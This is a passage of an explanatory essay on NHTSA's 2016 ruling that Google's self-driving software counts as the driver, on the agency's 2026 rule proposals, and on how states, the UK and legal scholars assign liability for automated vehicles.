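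| No. 108, lamps and signals | Let the SDS control signals and headlamp beams | Could not approve it through interpretation | Automatic control of turn signals and hazard lights |

The brake proposal is the most detailed, and it would supply the test that was missing in 2016. In a car without a pedal, the "service brake control" would be the part that turns an electronic command into braking force. Testers would use the manufacturer's specifications for the input instead of a set force on the pedal. Crowell explains that they would measure stopping distance from the moment the system sends the command, rather than from the moment someone applies force to the pedal, as in an ordinary car. NHTSA regards the two starting points as equivalent. That seems fair for the brakes alone, since neither test would include the time a human driver takes to react or the software takes to decide.

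AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, objected that emergency crews have historically used manual controls to handle vehicles, especially disabled ones, and urged NHTSA to preserve that ability. This concern is separate from a passenger's wish to stop the car, and good stopping distances do not address it. NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days after a law firm asked for more time (NHTSA, 2026).

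The lighting proposal came in October 2026. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*, reports that it would remove unnecessary manual controls and let manufacturers fit blue-green lamps showing that the automated system is in control. Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, reports that the lamps would be optional and would light up only when nobody is expected to watch the road.

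None of these proposals was final in early December 2026. A Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), quotes Morrison as expecting final rules soon and notes that the existing standards remain in force until then. In June, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* said that individual exemptions might become unnecessary once the updates were complete. That looks optimistic, since the rules on mirrors and on controls and displays have not yet been revised.

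### A return to Google's first suggestion

In 2015 Google first suggested that provisions mentioning a driver should not apply to a car without a human driver. NHTSA rejected this and treated the software as the driver instead. Its 2026 proposals for gear displays and windshields come closer to Google's original suggestion.

If the software were the driver under FMVSS No. 102, it would have to "see" the gear display. NHTSA reasons in *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) that the display has no safety purpose in a car with no human driver, because the system already has the information and nobody can misread the gear. The agency uses similar reasoning in its proposal on windshields, since those standards are based on the assumption that a person needs a clear view to drive safely. In both cases NHTSA would remove the requirement rather than ask whether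 software can satisfy it.

Google wanted these exceptions through an interpretation and offered its own assurance that the car would serve the purpose of each rule. NHTSA is instead proposing them through rulemaking, one standard at a time, after considering whether each requirement still meets a safety need. In place of the windshield rules, NHTSA has said that a manufacturer that fails to keep the car's sensors clear could face a defect finding, and that passengers will need some way to tell when it is safe to get out, such as a view of the road or a warning about approaching traffic.

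Not all the proposals follow this pattern. The brake proposal keeps the performance requirement and has the car's systems meet it, much as Google's second reading would have. The lighting proposal likewise lets the system operate signals that the car must still have. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 110 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) only specifies where to put a placard. NHTSA appears to choose the approach that suits each rule's purpose, which is more sensible than applying one meaning of "driver" everywhere.

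NHTSA has avoided changing the definition of "driver" in section 571.3, although it referred in 2016 to the need to amend it. The definition still describes a person sitting behind the steering control system. The agency's proposal on gear displays revises a single paragraph of FMVSS No. 102, and its windshield proposal adds exceptions to the sections that specify which vehicles the standards cover.

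### Testing how the car drives

Even if every proposal became final, a car could pass all the tests and still drive badly. Sidley notes that NHTSA acknowledged its brake proposal would not establish whether a car brakes when traffic requires it. On 10 March 2026, the agency announced that it would start developing performance requirements for the automated driving system itself, which it expects to lead to one or more new federal standards.

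NHTSA plans to ask for public comment on how to assess an ADS and then identify "behavioral competencies" that it can test objectively and repeatedly, according to the federal regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that officials hope to finish before President Trump's current term ends. The effort follows incidents in which Waymo's robotaxis drove through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. According to the Chinese report, NHTSA has already run pilot tests of intersection scenarios with several companies, using movable vehicles and pedestrian figures.

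An international approach relies less on a single pass-or-fail test. In June 2026 the United States voted for a United Nations technical regulation on automated driving. NHTSA had sought comment on a draft that called for a safety management system, a safety case (an organized argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring after the vehicle enters service. Such a review can cover situations that no test track reproduces, but it requires regulators to judge the quality of a company's evidence. Morrison wants the American standards to be objective enough that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets them, which will be much harder to achieve for behavior in traffic than for stopping distance.

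## What the letter means for the legal status of AI systems

NHTSA posted its answer to Google online in the second week of February 2016, and many headlines gave the software a broader legal status than the agency had. Korosec (2016) did so in the title *The Artificial Intelligence in Google's Self-Driving Cars Now Qualifies as Legal Driver*, though the article explained that driverless cars were still not legal for public use. Popular Science's *Google's Driverless Cars Will Be Legally Treated Like Human Drivers* went further. Dellinger, writing for the Daily Dot, announced that artificial intelligence was now "people, too". Crowe (2016) suggested in *Google Self-Driving Cars Are Legal Drivers, U.S. Rules* that passengers might not need a driving license, a subject NHTSA had not mentioned.

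IEEE Spectrum's *A Google Car Can Qualify As A Legal Driver* joked that a robotic car still couldn't vote or order a drink. It also said that any other company could now design its cars around an artificial driver, although NHTSA had limited its answer to Google's design.

Bryant Walker Smith, who chaired a national committee on emerging technology law, gave a more careful reading, reproduced in Stanford CIS's *The government has officially declared that autonomous cars are their own drivers*. Smith called the decision "a striking declaration" but said that computer drivers had not acquired rights or responsibilities, or become equivalent to people in law. He also called the decision "a mixed bag" for Google because it made some standards harder to meet, such as the rules on telltales (dashboard indicator lights).

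Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called the interpretation "significant". In a statement that Shepardson and Lienert reported, he added that "the burden remains on self-driving car manufacturers" to prove that their vehicles meet federal standards. That overstates what self-certification requires, though a company seeking an exemption must justify its request before receiving one.

### The dispute over Google's test record

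The sharpest criticism came from John Simpson, privacy project director at Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group. In *Feds to Google*, a news article that the group reposted, he called the letter "outrageous" and said NHTSA had ignored Google's own data. The data came from "disengagement reports", which California required companies to file about the times when a test car stopped driving itself because of a failure or a safety concern.

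Google's report covered September 2014 through November 2015, when its cars drove 424,331 miles in autonomous mode on public roads. According to Consumer Watchdog's *NHTSA Wrong To Say Computers Count As Drivers Of Robot Cars*, the system detected a failure and handed over control 272 times, and test drivers decided to take over another 69 times. That makes 341 disengagements, or one every 1,244 miles. The Los Angeles Times' *Who's the driver of that Google car?* mistakenly gave that rate for the 272 failures alone, which occurred about once every 1,560 miles.

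The most common cause that Consumer Watchdog listed was a "perception discrepancy", with 119 cases in which the sensors misperceived an object, such as an overhanging branch. Another 55 cases involved an unwanted maneuver, such as passing too close to a parked car. Drivers took over 23 times because of someone else's reckless behavior, and the system disengaged 13 times because of the weather. Road construction accounted for only three cases, but Google had told NHTSA that its system would respond properly to new construction zones.

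According to Government Technology's *Self-Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers Thousands of Times*, Google replied that it was not trying to minimize disengagements because it wanted the cars to hand over control readily so that engineers could learn from each case. Google also reported that the distance between disengagements that needed immediate manual control rose from 785 miles in the last quarter of 2014 to 5,318 miles a year later.

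Not every disengagement is a near-crash, but the counts still matter. Waymo, the company that Google's project became, said in the following year's report that its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many thousands of times during testing. California excluded these routine changes and counted only detected failures and cases in which safety required the driver to take over. Even at the improved rate, a car driven 12,000 miles a year would have needed someone to take over about twice a year.

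A smaller number, the count of accidents that test drivers prevented, is more useful for judging a car without controls. Fortune (2016) reported that Google's cars would have had 13 accidents if the test driver had not taken over, and would have been at fault in 10 of them. That is about one prevented accident every 33,000 miles. These cases suggest that the test drivers were partly responsible for the clean record Google had cited to NHTSA.

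Other companies' figures were far worse. Mercedes-Benz reported 1,031 disengagements in 1,738 miles, and Bosch 625 in 934. Consumer Watchdog cited these figures to argue that the whole industry still needed human drivers. If the companies counted disengagements in roughly the same way, the figures also show how far ahead Google was.

None of this shows that NHTSA misread the word "driver", because a system can be the driver even if it drives badly, and the agency had not certified that Google's system drove well. The figures are more relevant to Google's decision to remove the controls and to California's draft rule requiring a licensed person at the wheel. However, Google's planned car was supposed to stop safely after a failure, and the figures do not show how often stopping would have been enough.

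Simpson also asked, "Without a driver, who do you call when the robots fail?" This was a better question about the letter than whether the software was good enough, because NHTSA had called the software the driver without saying who would be responsible for its mistakes.

The Center for Auto Safety, whose director had wanted a separate rule for driverless cars, joined Consumer Watchdog and other groups in a letter to Foxx and NHTSA's administrator on 3 March 2016. The groups complained that the government had not held "a single public proceeding" on autonomous vehicles (Center for Auto Safety, 2016). They asked for a public docket covering any exemption petitions, and for a public meeting before NHTSA issued its model policy for the states. They also cited the disengagement figures, but their complaint about procedure would apply however well the cars drove. NHTSA can issue an interpretation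 without asking for comments, so the public had no formal say in who or what could be a driver.

### A driver that is also a piece of equipment

One could understand the letter as a precedent in at least three ways: as the first official recognition of an AI system as a legal actor, as a narrow interpretation of one word in a set of equipment rules, or as a way of making the manufacturer responsible for the driving.

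NHTSA called the software an "AI driver", but its second footnote classed this driver as "an item of motor vehicle equipment" under the Safety Act, the same legal category as a headlamp or a brake hose. Equipment cannot hold a license, owe a duty or pay damages, so this classification weakens the case for an AI legal actor, which rests on NHTSA's language.

Even without the footnote, the word "driver" could not have given the software much legal status. The federal vehicle standards impose duties on companies that make and sell vehicles and equipment. They mention drivers mainly to specify what a manufacturer must build, such as a switch that the driver can reach or a light that the driver can see. Treating the SDS as the driver changed what Google had to design and certify, but it gave the software no duties, because these standards impose none on human drivers either.

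The narrow interpretation therefore fits the text best, but it makes the letter look less influential than it was. An agency's reading can give lawmakers and other regulators an idea without binding them. Thilo Koslowski, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the Los Angeles Times that the new definition could speed up state legislation. Karl Brauer of Kelley Blue Book, quoted in Fortune's *Google Cars Just Got a Major Boost From U.S. Vehicle Regulators* (2016), thought that accepting AI as an alternative to human control could make it much simpler to get self-driving cars on the road.

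The view that the letter makes the manufacturer responsible also has support. If the driver is equipment, dangerous driving can be a product defect that the manufacturer must remedy through a recall, as Google had acknowledged. Bad driving by a human is normally the driver's fault and no reason for a recall.

This responsibility comes from the Safety Act, not the letter, and it is not always obvious which company has it. Google's executives had said they would probably work with established carmakers, so one company might write the software and another build the car. Under NHTSA's rules, the vehicle manufacturer is responsible for defects in equipment installed when the car is new, even if a supplier made the part. A recall does not compensate people the car has already injured or determine whether anyone broke a traffic law.

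### What remained with the states and the courts

Those questions mostly belong to the states. NHTSA (2017) told Pennsylvania legislators in written testimony that its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) leaves driver licensing, vehicle registration, traffic law, insurance and liability to the states, while NHTSA sets and enforces the vehicle standards. *Feds to Google* noted when the letter came out that it did not override any state policy. Vincent (2021) later described a "patchwork" of state rules making up for the lack of federal regulation of an automated vehicle's driver.

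Alston & Bird (2016), a law firm that cited NHTSA's letter, wanted states to confirm that federal standards prevail over conflicting state laws on autonomous vehicles. It argued that uncertainty would lead to litigation and delay technology that could save lives. Federal standards already largely prevail on vehicle design, because when one covers an aspect of performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical. But a state can still require a licensed person in the car without contradicting NHTSA's view of who operates equipment such as the headlamps.

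Compensation is also mainly a matter of state law. Under the Safety Act, complying with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law, the law that courts develop through their decisions. An injured person can therefore sue over a car that met every standard. However, the Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) that such a claim fails if it conflicts with the purpose of a federal standard. NHTSA did not claim in its letter to restrict such suits, and Google could not have defended against one by arguing that the software, as the driver, should be sued instead.

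A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows that the software's role may matter little to a prosecutor. An Uber test car was driving itself when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with a bicycle. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes this as the first known American death involving an autonomous vehicle and reports that federal investigators faulted the safety driver for inattention. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. NHTSA's interpretation would not have covered the Uber car, which had a steering wheel with a person behind it. Even if the interpretation had applied, a federal definition written for vehicle standards would not have decided guilt under Arizona criminal law.

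### Who answers for a traffic violation

Lawmakers have since dealt with the driverless car in several ways, and most of them name a person or company to answer for it.

| Law or policy | Who or what is the driver or operator | Who answers for a violation |
|---|---|---|
| California draft rules, December 2015 | A licensed person in the car | That person |
| US Transportation Department policy, 2018 | The term may include an automated system | Not decided |
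| Texas statute, as enacted in 2017 | The owner of the automated driving system, for traffic law | That owner |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | No general answer; the Act assigns duties directly | An authorised company or a licensed operator |
| California statute of 2024, operative July 2026 | No new definition | The manufacturer receives a notice |

California's 2015 draft regulations would have barred Google's car because they required a steering wheel and a licensed person able to take over. Google expressed its "grave disappointment", according to Consumer Watchdog's *The Most Common Reasons Real Drivers Seize Control*. The draft made it simple for police to know whom to ticket, but it would have denied driverless travel to blind and disabled people, among others, as *Feds to Google* pointed out. The state dropped the requirement and created a legal route for cars without a human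 driver in 2018.

That left a problem for traffic enforcement. A 2012 California law defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. In a robotaxi, that might be the company, or arguably a passenger who presses a start button. The 2024 law avoids the question of who the operator is by letting an officer send a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. Unlike a ticket, the notice carries no fine, and its effect depends on what the department, which also controls the company's permit, does with the information.

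Texas came closest to treating the software like a person. Its 2017 statute deems the automated driving system to be licensed to operate the vehicle, but the same section makes the system's owner the operator for the purpose of traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the car. The system can therefore have a license, at least as a legal fiction, without being responsible under traffic law. This arrangement works well for a company that runs its own fleet, but it is less clear how it applies to a privately bought car, because the buyer may own the vehicle while the manufacturer keeps the rights to the software.

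The US Transportation Department, NHTSA's parent agency, built most directly on the idea in the Google letter. In its October 2018 policy document, *Automated Vehicles 3.0*, it said it would interpret and adapt the terms "driver" and "operator" to include automated systems, subject to the usual public comment requirements. This policy was broader than the letter, which covered one design and one set of standards. It matters most for federal trucking rules, which give drivers personal duties such as observing limits on working hours. The policy did not transfer those duties to software or decide who would be responsible if an automated truck broke a traffic law.

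The UK's Act does the most to separate driving from responsibility. Before the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving, a company must take responsibility for how it drives, and regulators can fine that company or withdraw the authorisation. The "user-in-charge", a person in a position to take control, is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for oversight. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government has aimed to put the whole system into effect in the second half of 2027.

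A law that states who must pay or comply is better than stretching the word "driver" to cover software, because it does not make responsibility depend on a metaphor. But such a law requires a legislature to act, and in 2016 NHTSA had only the existing text to work with.

### A computer driver with a human's duty of care

The most developed proposal for American law comes from *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), by William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in the safety of automated vehicles. They want legislatures to create a category of "computer driver". The computer would be treated as the driver when judging its conduct, and a person injured by its careless driving could sue the manufacturer for negligence.

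Koopman and Widen, in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, would apply the same negligence test to automated driving that courts apply to people. A court or jury could find negligence whenever the system failed to match the care of an attentive, unimpaired human in similar circumstances. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, stresses that the comparison is with a reasonable driver, not an average one. This difference could decide a case if, for example, a robotaxi fleet had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers but one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom any careful person would have seen. The fleet's good record would not excuse the manufacturer, just as years of safe driving do not excuse a person who runs a red light.

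Product liability law already allows claims against manufacturers, so Koopman justifies the proposed negligence rule on practical grounds. A product claim may require experts to show what was wrong with the design of a very complicated system, which is out of proportion to an ordinary collision. Under a negligence rule, the court can look at what the car did. Manufacturers would also benefit, because they could argue that the other party was partly to blame, as defendants in car accident cases do now.

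One difficulty with a human standard is that computers and people make different mistakes. A system might brake sharply for a shadow, which no attentive person would do, yet avoid collisions that no person could. A human standard easily covers the first kind of case, but it is too lenient when a manufacturer could have prevented the harm at low cost and a reasonable human could not. Product liability would still be available for such cases, and Koopman wants to keep it for its more usual role.

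Liability is harder to assign when a car shares the driving with a person. Koopman warns against turning that person into a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing. The rules he and his co-author propose for transferring liability therefore depend on whether the car monitored its driver effectively and whether a person in that position should reasonably have known to intervene. NHTSA did not face this problem in 2016 because nobody in Google's car could take over.

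Widen and Koopman's category has almost the same name as NHTSA's "AI driver", but they use it to attribute careless driving to a company, whereas NHTSA used its category to decide how equipment rules apply to a car. They call for new statutes because they do not think existing law settles how to attribute careless driving in this way. They also want the federal government to keep regulating equipment and the states to keep regulating drivers.

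NHTSA's footnote makes that division somewhat harder to maintain. If the driver is equipment, a federal agency can regulate how well it drives, which the states have traditionally controlled through licensing and traffic law. Browne (2017) argued in *Self-Driving Cars* that the technology breaks down the old separation between federal and state regulators. NHTSA's plan for federal performance requirements for automated driving also suggests that this separation is weakening. Widen and Koopman's legal fiction would at least keep questions of fault in state courts.

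Few scholars appear to have used the Google letter in the debate about whether AI systems should be legal persons, which can hold their own rights and duties, as companies do. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) says there is little doubt that a state could grant AI systems some kind of legal personality, and cites the "automated driving system entity" as a proposal to do so for the sake of liability. That example is weaker than it sounds, because Australia's National Transport Commission, which developed the term for its planned driverless-car law, applies it to the company that takes responsibility for the system, not the software.

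The letter would not help an advocate of AI personhood much. A company can be a useful defendant because it has assets and people who can change what it does. Google's self-driving system had neither, and the manufacturer could already be sued, fined and ordered to recall its cars.
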